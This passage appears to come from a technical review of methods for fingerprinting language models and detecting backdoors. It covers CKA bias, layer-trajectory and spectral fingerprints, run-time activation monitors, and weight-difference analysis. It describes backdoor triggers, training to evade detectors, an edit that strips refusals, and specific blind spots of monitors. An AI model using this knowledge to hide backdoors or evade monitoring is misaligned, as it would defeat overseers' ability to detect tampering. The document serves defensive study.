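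The coordinates of two models don't correspond, so REEF uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relationships between texts. For each model, it builds a table of how similar each text's hidden state is to every other text's, and then measures how well the two tables agree. Let X and Y contain the two models' hidden states, with one row per text and the mean subtracted from each column. The linear version is

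CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from scale. Rotating or reordering either model's coordinates leaves the score unchanged.

With Llama-2-7b as the reference, its descendants averaged 0.96 and unrelated models 0.24. Llemma still scored 0.996 after its 700 billion extra tokens.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found two problems with this use of CKA. One is a statistical bias. They generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each representing 200 texts with 8,192 coordinates, and CKA gave them a similarity of 0.976. In so many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so each text resembles only itself. CKA compares each set's table of similarities between texts, and these two tables match only because both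 have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For n texts and d coordinates, the expected score is about d/(d + n), which gives 0.976 here.

A corrected formula, which sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for the number of texts, reduced the score to 0.001. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) had already demonstrated the bias and the correction on random data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reaches nearly the same correction with a permutation method, which shuffles the data to estimate how much similarity arises by chance. That method also works for measures without a correction formula, so a checker could use it to calibrate similarities between sets of descriptors.

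Real hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the bias is much smaller in practice. When Tang and colleagues applied REEF to 14 models, the correction lowered the average for unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646.

Unrelated models still look similar after the correction. Seven language models, none derived from another, had corrected similarities between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so architecture explains part of the similarity and training adds to it. Models trained to predict similar text may come to organise it in similar ways.

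A high REEF score does not prove that one model descends from another. In the test with 14 models, Qwen3-1.7b had a higher corrected similarity to Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than to its own Instruct version (0.674). Qwen3-1.7b and Qwen2.5-7b come from the same developer, but neither is a fine-tuned version of the other.

The original paper's much lower scores seem to depend on its reference model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) also ran REEF in *Ghost in the Transformer*. Two unrelated models scored 0.25 and 0.27 against Llama-2-7b, but two scored 0.75 and 0.83 against Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's real descendants scored between 0.85 and 0.89. Tang and colleagues' seven models didn't include Llama 2.

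REEF can also miss real descendants. *FNF* reports a test in which a pruning method removed half of each model's weights. CKA between the original and the pruned model fell to 0.28 for LLaMA2-7B-chat and 0.001 for Vicuna, while the FNF scores were 0.50 and 0.68.

Ranking candidate parents works better than applying one threshold to every model. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), REEF ranked the right base model first for all 48 descendants. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) included close relatives of the right parent among the candidates, and REEF ranked the right parent first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. But a ranking always puts some model first, even if the suspect model's parent is not on the list or it has no parent.

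### Following the hidden state through the layers

TrFP rests on the idea that two models can reach similar hidden states by different steps. Tang and colleagues ran each model on 200 texts from ToxiGen, a collection for testing the detection of toxic language. For the last token of each text, they recorded the hidden state before the first layer, h₀, and after each layer, h₁, h₂ and so on. They then computed three descriptors for each step from hₗ to hₗ₊₁:

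- ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖, the size of the layer's update relative to the state it receives;
- δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, the change in relative update size from the previous layer (zero for the first layer);
- eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖, the distance of the new state from the starting point.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8) to (6, 0). The first update is (3, 4), which has length 5. The starting state also has length 5, so ρ is 1 and e is 5. The second update is (0, −8), which has length 8, and the state before it has length 10, so ρ is 0.8 and δ is −0.2. The final state differs from the starting state by (3, −4), so e is still 5, because the second update, though longer than the first, partly reversed it.

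All three descriptors depend only on lengths, so reordering or rotating the coordinates doesn't change them. Rotation would, by contrast, disrupt descriptors of single hidden-state coordinates. However, each length combines thousands of units, so a change in a few of them may barely affect it.

TrFP then standardises the descriptors. For each layer and descriptor, it subtracts the average over the 200 texts, then divides by that descriptor's typical deviation across the whole model. The resulting values show how the texts differ from one another, for example whether layer 10 updates one text's state more than most. Subtracting the average removes any change that raises a descriptor equally for every text, so anyone checking for tampering should store the averages too.

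To compare two models, TrFP pairs layers at the same relative depth. For each text and layer pair, it treats each model's three standardised numbers as a vector and computes the cosine between the two vectors, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The similarity is the average of these cosines, and TrFP treats the models as related if it is at least 0.5.

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on seven model families with eight models each, including base, Instruct, fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions (a distilled model learns from another model's outputs). They compared each base and Instruct version with every other model, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Among the rival methods, PCS and ICS compare weights, while REEF, CREF and AttnDiff compare internal activity using CKA.

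| Method | Average, related | Average, unrelated | Related pairs accepted | Unrelated pairs rejected | Storage for Llama 2 7B (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% | 26,703 |
| ICS | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% | 384 |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% | 3.1 |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% | 0.008 |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% | 0.70 |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |

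TrFP was the only method without an error, but the comparison favours it because every method had to use a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would have rejected many of the unrelated pairs that REEF and AttnDiff accepted. The paper does not report AUROC, which would have compared the methods without a threshold.

TrFP's fingerprint stays below 0.3 MiB even for models with hundreds of billions of weights, because it stores only three numbers for each layer of the model and each text. Storing nine descriptors for every hidden-state coordinate of an 8-billion-weight Llama model would take about 4.5 MiB per text, or 900 MiB for 200 texts. A fingerprint that describes each layer as a whole takes much less space, but it is less likely to detect a local change.

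The researchers also trained models to evade TrFP. Within 1,000 training steps, similarity to the original fell towards −1 on the attacker's own texts, but it stayed above 0.5 on texts the attacker had not seen. Someone hiding a backdoor would instead want to keep the fingerprint unchanged. The result suggests that they could also do this on texts they know, so a checker should keep the probe set secret.

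### Lineage from the weights alone

Other methods use the singular-value spectra of weight matrices and need no probe texts. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) starts with the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly attention connects each pair of tokens. An engineer can alter both matrices without changing the model's behaviour if the changes cancel in their product. *SELF* therefore takes the 256 largest singular values of that product, and 256 eigenvalues of a related product, from each of the first eight layers. It measures the distance between two models as the sum of the absolute differences between their values, after scaling.

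Descendants of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B were at a distance of at most 21 from their parents, and unrelated models were at least 34 away. The researchers set the threshold at 24 after seeing this gap.

Wang and colleagues use similar products and compare only the largest singular values, which leaves out the part of the spectrum where fine-tuning is easiest to see. They cite earlier research that found fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values, while the large ones stay stable.

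*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a "spectral entropy", which measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread and is unrelated to oscillations. The method uses the gate matrix, which controls how much each feed-forward neuron contributes, and averages the results within eight groups of layers. Its AUROC on 120 pairs of models was 0.987.

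*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) summarises each weight matrix by how quickly its spectrum falls off, which barely changes after the original training. This method matched 126 of 128 derived models to the right one of eight base models. But LLaMA-7b had a similarity of 0.92 to Llama-2-7b, even though their developers trained them separately, so this method also works better for ranking candidate base models than for testing similarity against a fixed threshold.

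### Using the remaining differences as an alarm

A lineage fingerprint could reveal that a provider has replaced a model with an unrelated one. But a fingerprint that barely changes under fine-tuning is poor at detecting fine-tuning, even if it is good evidence of ancestry.

SELF measures a distance of 0.6330 between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, and the same distance for an "abliterated" version, meaning one whose weights someone has edited to stop it refusing requests. The identical distances suggest that the editor started from the Instruct version and did not change the query and key matrices in the first eight layers. If so, SELF would find no difference between the two versions, even though the edit removed a safety behaviour.

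Small differences could still be useful if harmless changes produced even smaller ones. The published scores allow a rough comparison. A score of 0 means identical in SELF, whereas the other methods use 1.

| Method | Weights reordered, same function | Weights rounded | Model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNF | 0.997–0.999 | Not reported | 0.596–0.964 |
| REEF, as run by Tang and colleagues | 0.9998–0.9999 | 0.73–0.85 | 0.995–0.9998 |
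| TrFP | 0.997–0.998 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.9993–0.9999 |
| SELF | 0.005 | 0.004–0.016 | 0.46–21 |
| Gate-matrix entropy (He and colleagues) | Not reported | 0.91–0.93 | 0.97–1.00 |

Reordering the weights lowered TrFP's similarity score more than 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning did. Reordering changes nothing in exact arithmetic, and the drop came from rounding errors in the calculation. A similarity threshold strict enough to detect that fine-tuning would therefore also flag a harmless reordering.

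However, the fine-tuned models in this comparison came from Llama 2, while the reordered and rounded ones came from other families. Llama 2 may also be unusual, since related pairs in TrFP's main test averaged only 0.887. One possible cause is that a few texts produce extreme values in Llama 2 and pull each layer's average away from the ordinary texts. The ordinary texts would then all deviate from the average in the same direction, so their cosines would be close to 1 almost regardless of the fine-tuning. Subtracting the median instead of the average would test this explanation.

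He and colleagues' comparison is fairer because it uses models from one family. Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version had a similarity of 1.0000, but rounding the Instruct version lowered its similarity to the unrounded version to 0.93 at 4 bits and 0.91 at 8 bits. By this measure, rounding changed the model more than training it to follow instructions did.

SELF ranks the changes more usefully, placing every fine-tuned model at least 29 times as far from its parent as any rounded model is. Its distances are small but could reveal ordinary fine-tuning, though they would miss some edits, such as the one that produced the abliterated model. SELF still adds little as a way to detect changes, because anyone with both sets of weights can already compare them exactly.

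For a checker who relies on activations, the most promising candidate is δ, TrFP's measure of how the update changes between neighbouring layers. Tang and colleagues also tested each descriptor alone:

| Descriptor used | Average similarity after fine-tuning | Average similarity after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, relative update | 0.833 | 0.765 |
| δ, change between neighbouring layers | 0.569 | 0.717 |
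| e, distance from the start | 0.959 | 0.792 |
| All three | 0.9996 | 0.880 |

Only δ, the descriptor that depends most directly on the order of the layers, changed more after fine-tuning than after rounding. This is mildly encouraging for dynamical descriptors, but the fine-tuned and rounded models again came from different families, and some of the fine-tuning was very heavy.

These figures also reflect little of the information in δ. The cosine between two nonzero numbers is always 1 or −1, so the score measures only how often a text stays on the same side of the average. After fine-tuning, this happened in nearly four cases out of five. Comparing the actual values could reveal smaller changes.

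A checker should also avoid averaging everything into one score. With 32 layers and 200 texts, TrFP averages 6,400 cosines, so if the cosine for one text at one layer fell from 1 to −1, the similarity would drop by only 0.0003. Keeping the values separate would keep such a change visible, but the checker would then need a benign reference distribution for the same model. The published tests of TrFP cover ordinary derivatives and attempts to hide a model's origin, so they don't show how δ responds to a backdoor.

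## Catching a backdoor at the moment it is triggered

A run-time monitor checks each input without changing the model. It compares the model's activity on a new request with its activity on ordinary requests, so it needs neither an earlier version of the model nor a set of clean updates. It also has a better chance of catching a dormant backdoor than a test that uses a probe set, because the probe set will rarely contain the trigger. Anyone using the backdoor has to include the trigger in the model's input, where the monitor may detect it.

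*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor lets an operator hold back single requests and answer the rest, whereas an operator who suspects a whole model can only keep it or discard it. Monitors may also catch attacks that comparing model versions could not, such as the backdoors described in *STAR* (2026), which work through the prompt and exploit the model's reasoning without changing the weights.

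### From hidden states to an alarm

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor called Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF). Its "fingerprint" describes how a model processes one input, so it is neither a change fingerprint nor a lineage fingerprint. LCF works on the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything:

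1. Record the hidden state h before and after every layer, and subtract: δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.
2. For each coordinate of δₗ, subtract its average over 200 clean examples and divide by its standard deviation over those examples. The layer's score sₗ is the length of the resulting vector.
3. Standardise each layer's score in the same way, so that layers with large scores don't dominate.
4. Combine the standardised scores of all layers into one Mahalanobis distance, D, using the same shrinkage method as MIST.
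5. If D exceeds a threshold, return a fixed refusal. Otherwise let the model answer as usual.

Dividing by the normal spread gives small deviations more weight in coordinates whose changes vary little across clean inputs. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, whose changes average 1.0 and 0.20 on clean inputs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.01. For a new input, they change by 1.5 and 0.25. The first change is one standard deviation above average and the second is five, so the layer's score is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. Nearly all of the score comes from the second coordinate, although its change was only 0.05 above average.

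To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 clean examples in turn, recompute the averages and covariance of the layer scores from the other 199, and score the example they left out. Scoring an example against statistics that include it would make it look more typical than it should. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

The calculation adds less than 0.1% to the running time, since the model has to compute the hidden states anyway.

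### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues put 14 backdoors into each of four language models, with one backdoor per copy of the model. Half of the backdoors made the model's answers negative in tone, and half made it refuse to answer. The seven kinds of trigger ranged from one inserted token to a rewrite of the whole prompt in a particular style. Attack success in the table is the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked. Where the monitor was on, an input also had to get past it to count as a success.

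| Model | Layers | Attack success without LCF | With LCF, after exclusions | With LCF, all 14 backdoors | Clean inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 97.6% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The excluded models are one backdoored copy of Llama-3-8B and one of Qwen2.5-14B. Both had the negative-tone backdoor with a trigger drawn at random from several, and both also misbehaved on clean inputs. Clean and triggered activity were hard to tell apart, and the monitor missed about 77% of triggered inputs.

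These copies could reasonably be left out, because LCF is meant for dormant backdoors and ordinary testing would probably expose a model that misbehaves without a trigger. But an operator who missed the misbehaviour would calibrate LCF on it, and the monitor would then treat it as normal. The averages over all 14 backdoors are a better guide for an operator who can't rule this out.

LCF reduced attack success to 5% or less in 49 of the 56 combinations. Apart from the excluded copies, the worst result was on Llama-3-8B, where 30% of inputs with one combined trigger got through. A simpler version that monitored only the third layer from the end let through 0.5% of the same inputs, so combining all the layers can dilute a strong local signal. But on Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded an average of 14.2% of the time against the single-layer version, compared with 0.9% against LCF. The most informative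 layer varied with the model and the trigger, so an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the best layer in advance.

Attackers can also adapt to the detector. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep LCF's score low, some triggered inputs escaped detection. How many did so depended on the type of trigger and how strongly the training pushed the score down. Monitoring all layers was much harder to evade than monitoring one.

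### Refusing one ordinary request in seven

Few services could accept a false-alarm rate of 15%. A service with a million ordinary requests a day would refuse about 150,000 of them, and if false alarms were independent, a user who sent ten harmless messages would have an 80% chance of at least one refusal. Triggered requests are also likely to be very rare, so nearly every alarm would be false, as with rare malicious updates.

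CleanGen, which checks each token against a trusted clean model, allowed 3.7% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B, more than LCF did on either model. But it spoiled only 3.6% and 1.6% of the answers to clean inputs, while LCF refused about 15% of those inputs.

The threshold was supposed to refuse only 10%, but the rate was above 10% in 53 of the 56 combinations. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a small calibration set, but random variation should push the rate below 10% about as often as above it. The leave-one-out step probably contributes, because it recomputes only the combination across layers. Each example still affects the coordinate averages and spreads in step 2, which makes its score, and therefore the threshold, slightly too low.

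A service could aim for fewer false alarms, and it would have more calibration data than someone who judges updates. Each clean update in a reference distribution requires a training run, whereas ordinary requests arrive all day. An operator could calibrate on thousands of them instead of 200, provided that few were malicious. However, the attack-success figures above all use the 10% target, and a stricter threshold would let more triggered inputs through.

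The operator could also send flagged requests to a slower second check instead of refusing them. If each check cost as much as generating an answer, this would add about 15% to the service's computing bill.

The calibration examples also have to resemble the service's real traffic. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions did not work as a reference for an email assistant or for questions about code. A monitor could therefore raise false alarms when customers start using a model for something new, even if nobody has changed or attacked it.

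### How uncertainty changes along a prompt

The hidden state is a running total, so δₗ is what layer l added. LCF uses layer depth as its time axis only in a limited sense, because it tests whether these contributions are unusual and does not measure autocorrelation or frequency. A study of harmful prompts is closer to the proposed descriptors because it follows a quantity from token to token.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, multiplied the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last. This gives a provisional prediction of the next token, whose entropy measures the model's uncertainty at that layer. The entropy values, one per prompt token, form a trace for the whole layer rather than for a single unit.

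They compared features that ignore the order of the values, such as the mean, with features that depend on it. One order-dependent feature is Kendall's τ, the share of all position pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls, which ranges from −1 to 1. Another is monotonicity, the share of single steps that go in a chosen direction. The traces 5,4,3,2 and 2,4,3,5 have the same mean and standard deviation, but τ is −1 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

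The researchers tested the features on all six pairings of three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of ordinary ones. The table shows the average AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Feature of the entropy trace | Depends on order? | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ | Yes | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
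| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Yes | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.542 |
| Mean | No | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Standard deviation | No | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.585 |
| Maximum | No | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that static summaries reveal little and that changes along the prompt reveal much more. Their results support a weaker claim. The trend features worked on all three models, while each static feature worked well on at most one. But the standard deviation nearly matched monotonicity on Qwen3-8B, and the maximum outperformed both trend features on Gemma-7B. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean reached 0.912, compared with 0.865 for monotonicity.

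Lag-1 autocorrelation, the only order-dependent feature here that came from the original proposal, performed close to chance at this depth. The useful information was in the overall trend, which autocorrelation does not measure directly.

The trend may also reflect the kind of text more than its harmfulness. At the earliest layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, the maximum entropy already gave an AUROC of 0.930. The study did not compare entropy with a simple measure such as prompt length. Most of its "jailbreaks" are plain harmful requests rather than attempts to get around safety training, and the Llama and Gemma versions it used are base models, which have not been trained to refuse requests.

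The effect disappeared with a harder set of harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste or a fictional biography of an identity thief. With these prompts, monotonicity gave AUROCs of 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones.

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) measured how far each layer's hidden state lay on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary learned from labelled prompts, using nine models. These positions explained most of their detector's performance, and changes between layers added little. The full detector had an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.954 for a version that used only positions relative to a linear boundary. A network trained only on the layer-to-layer differences reached 0.945.

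These results are compatible with LCF's because Sim and Park had labelled examples of harmful prompts, so they could learn which directions in the hidden state matter. LCF has only clean examples, and subtracting neighbouring layers removes content that the hidden state carries forward. When Min and colleagues compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3-8B, the layer differences separated triggered from clean inputs best. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) uses a related signal, the cosine similarity between consecutive layers, to flag backdoored inputs to models that handle images and text.

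### Why an unusual input does not reveal a modified model

The entropy study supports using order-dependent descriptors to judge inputs, because the trend features separated two kinds of prompt within one unchanged model. Testing whether these descriptors can detect a modified model requires the reverse experiment, with the same text and different weights. A descriptor that depends mostly on the text will be useful for sorting prompts, but a small change in the weights may hardly affect it.

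LCF removes some of the evidence that a change fingerprint would need. The operator calibrates it on the model in use, which may already contain a backdoor. If installing the backdoor shifted the model's activity on ordinary text, that shift becomes part of the normal range. A checker could instead keep the coordinate averages from the approved model and compare them with the new version's averages on the same texts. This comparison would be a change fingerprint, and it would need its own reference distribution of clean updates.

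LCF can also raise an alarm when nobody has tampered with the model. When Min and colleagues ran it on models without backdoors, it flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules. It flagged every email and coding question that contained a hidden instruction to do something else. It also flagged harmful requests in plain words, from 27% of them on Llama-3-8B to 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Catching several kinds of attack is useful in a monitor, but an operator can't tell from the score whether the problem lies in the model or in the prompt.

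### What activation monitors miss

LCF is a form of anomaly detection on activations. It learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever differs. It works only if bad behaviour produces unusual activity and ordinary behaviour does not.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this assumption on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first group of names, then had to recognise when a model used the faulty rule on harder questions. The average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic for both models, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on other tasks with Llama 3.1 8B.

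On three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently on the test questions, which explains some of those failures. It had learned to on the other two, judging the sentiment of a text and the population of cities, but the detectors still did little better than guessing. Detection usually became harder when Johnston and colleagues replaced a single pair of names with many, which suggests that some of the detectors' apparent successes came partly from recognising the name.

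Different activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The AUROCs of two common methods had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, and switching to sparse autoencoder features hardly changed the pattern. Detectors based on how much each attention head affected the answer were less similar (a correlation of 0.60), but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results. Adding more descriptors of the same activations may therefore do little to help on the tasks where current detectors fail.

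SpecGuard, the monitor by Wen and colleagues, works without the large model's activations. Many services speed up a large model by letting a small "draft" model propose tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a backdoor is triggered, the large model usually rejects more proposals from a clean draft model, and SpecGuard uses this increase to detect the backdoor. For four backdoors with short, fixed responses, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.97, and a threshold that caught 95% of triggered requests flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones. Backdoor behaviour that resembles a normal answer is especially hard to detect.

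For a backdoor that steered conversations about technology towards a chosen brand, SpecGuard's AUROC was only 0.57, and three other detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.66. The backdoor worked on only 44% of triggered requests, so even a detector that recognised every successful case and guessed on the others would score 0.72. All four detectors fell short of that, presumably because a fluent recommendation looks much like an ordinary answer.

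Wen and colleagues also found that averaging can hide a brief signal. For backdoors with fixed responses, the draft model's proposals failed mostly in the first few tokens. When 200 tokens of ordinary text followed the malicious response, the average over the whole answer gave an AUROC of 0.54, while the first eight tokens still gave 0.89. A descriptor computed over a long trace could miss a short disturbance in the same way.

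What a monitor can detect also depends on where it takes its measurements. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *DetectViT* that detectors based on an image model's internal summary of a picture miss backdoors in the classification head, which processes that summary afterwards. Their monitor measures how attention heads differ from one another, and against one attack it caught every triggered image with a false alarm rate of 0.17%. LCF would similarly miss a backdoor confined to a language model's output matrix, because all the hidden states would be unchanged.

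LCF also measures only the prompt, so it can't detect a change in the model's behaviour partway through an answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the hidden states while the model writes and measures their distance from both harmless and malicious examples, so it needs a collection of known jailbreaks.

LCF is also poor at detecting ordinary mistakes. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. In some layers the scores varied more for wrong answers, but they were not consistently higher, so a test based on distance from the average could not separate them from right answers.

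Anomaly detection may be more useful when added to another safeguard. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a guard model, trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, with two anomaly detectors, one based on the Mahalanobis distance of activations and the other on how unexpected the text was. Together they raised the share of failures caught by an average of 7 percentage points. The activation detector helped most on test sets whose activations were far from the guard model's usual range.

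## Reading a fine-tuning change from the weights

Anyone who has the weights of both versions of a model can subtract one set from the other. The subtraction is exact, requires no probe texts, and covers parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. MIST also relies on a trusted earlier version, but it compares the two versions' activity. Working out what billions of small weight differences do is harder, and most methods begin with the singular value decomposition.

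### Splitting a weight difference into directions

Let ΔW = W_new − W_old for one matrix of the network. If the matrix receives activations a, the new version adds ΔWa to what the old version would have produced. The decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

In each piece, the right singular vector v is an input pattern, the left singular vector u is the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of that addition. Both vectors have length 1.

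Suppose a LoRA adapter with r = 1 has the column B = (3, 4) and the row A = (2, 1, 2). Then BA has the rows (6, 3, 6) and (8, 4, 8). Its singular value decomposition has a single piece, with σ = 15, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). The update adds (15, 20) to the output for the activations (1, 1, 1). It adds nothing for the activations (1, 0, −1), because they are at right angles to v. A dormant backdoor could similarly be a large change in the weights that has no effect until the right pattern appears.

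Full fine-tuning usually produces many nonzero singular values, so analysts keep only the largest. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a reason to expect a backdoor to appear among these. If training repeatedly adjusts a matrix to fit one fixed input v, every step adds some column times vᵀ, so the total change has only one nonzero singular value, regardless of the number of steps. In real training, a matrix's inputs vary between examples, but poisoned examples share a trigger.

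### Monitoring the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the left singular vectors to monitor a fine-tuned model. They take the 20 leading vectors of the weight difference for each of the two matrices in a layer that add to the residual stream. They then run the model on ordinary conversations, compute the cosine between each token's hidden state and each vector, and record the lowest and highest values for each vector. A later input raises an alarm if any of its cosines falls outside the recorded range for that vector.

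After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for any given range and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum, so with t ranges the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The method skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's words and the model's, which gives 2,320 ranges in a 32-layer model. After 45,000 conversations, that chance is therefore at most about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs.

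| How the backdoor entered the model | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

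The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that detection worked poorly on that row's model because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with rarer words, the detection rate by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

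An alarm also doesn't show that a backdoor works. The fully fine-tuned backdoors matured at about training step 250, but the monitor flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three trigger types at step 100. It apparently detects the model's new sensitivity to certain words, which may develop before the harmful behaviour is reliable.

The directions were a more reliable signal than the overall size of the change in activations. On five models with poisoned feedback, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A detector that measured only how far apart the two versions' activations were caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the researchers decomposed the new weights alone, without using the earlier version, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

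The same directions can help an auditor find out what a fine-tune was for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model summarise those with the most extreme cosines. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. They also tried 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, and Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in them.

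### Entropy and kurtosis without a trace

Other detectors ignore the directions and use only the singular values. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters. For every attention head, they decompose the updates to the query matrix, the value matrix and the sum of the two. They keep the eight largest singular values and eight summaries of the whole list, including:

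- spectral entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values;
- effective rank, e^H, which estimates how many directions the update really uses;
- excess kurtosis, taken across the singular values.

Entropy and kurtosis have nearly the same formulas as the proposed descriptors, but here they describe a list of singular values and not a trace. The two lists below have the same total:

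| Singular values | Spectral entropy | Effective rank | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.84 | 2.3 | −0.67 |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 1.36 | 3.9 | −1.00 |

Low entropy means that one direction dominates the update, and it has no bearing on how fast any unit's activity varies along a text.

Pitzalis and colleagues tested the classifier on kinds of adapter that they had left out of its training:

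| Left out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each of four attacks on a news-sorting task | 0.910–0.989 |
| An attack on an instruction-following dataset | 0.635 |
| Each adapter rank from 8 to 1,024 | 0.981–1.000 |
| Adapter rank 2,048 | 0.960 |
| LoRA and three close variants, each in turn | 0.992–1.000 |
| AdaLoRA, which gives some matrices a higher rank than others | 0.263 |

On the four news attacks, the classifier's accuracy was 89% to 97%. These accuracies are optimistic because the researchers set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters, which a real user wouldn't know. On AdaLoRA, the classifier did worse than guessing, mostly scoring clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. AUROC was at least 0.99 for each of five base models, but the classifier's training data included adapters for those models, so these scores don't show that it would work on a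 new base model.

A detector that works on familiar attacks may fail on new ones. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used five measures, including spectral entropy and kurtosis, to classify all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three base models. The test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the training adapters. When Pitzalis and colleagues ran a version of this detector on the four news attacks, leaving each out of training in turn, its average AUROC was 0.47, about chance level. Their version used only five numbers per adapter, whereas the full method uses 20, so the full method may do better.

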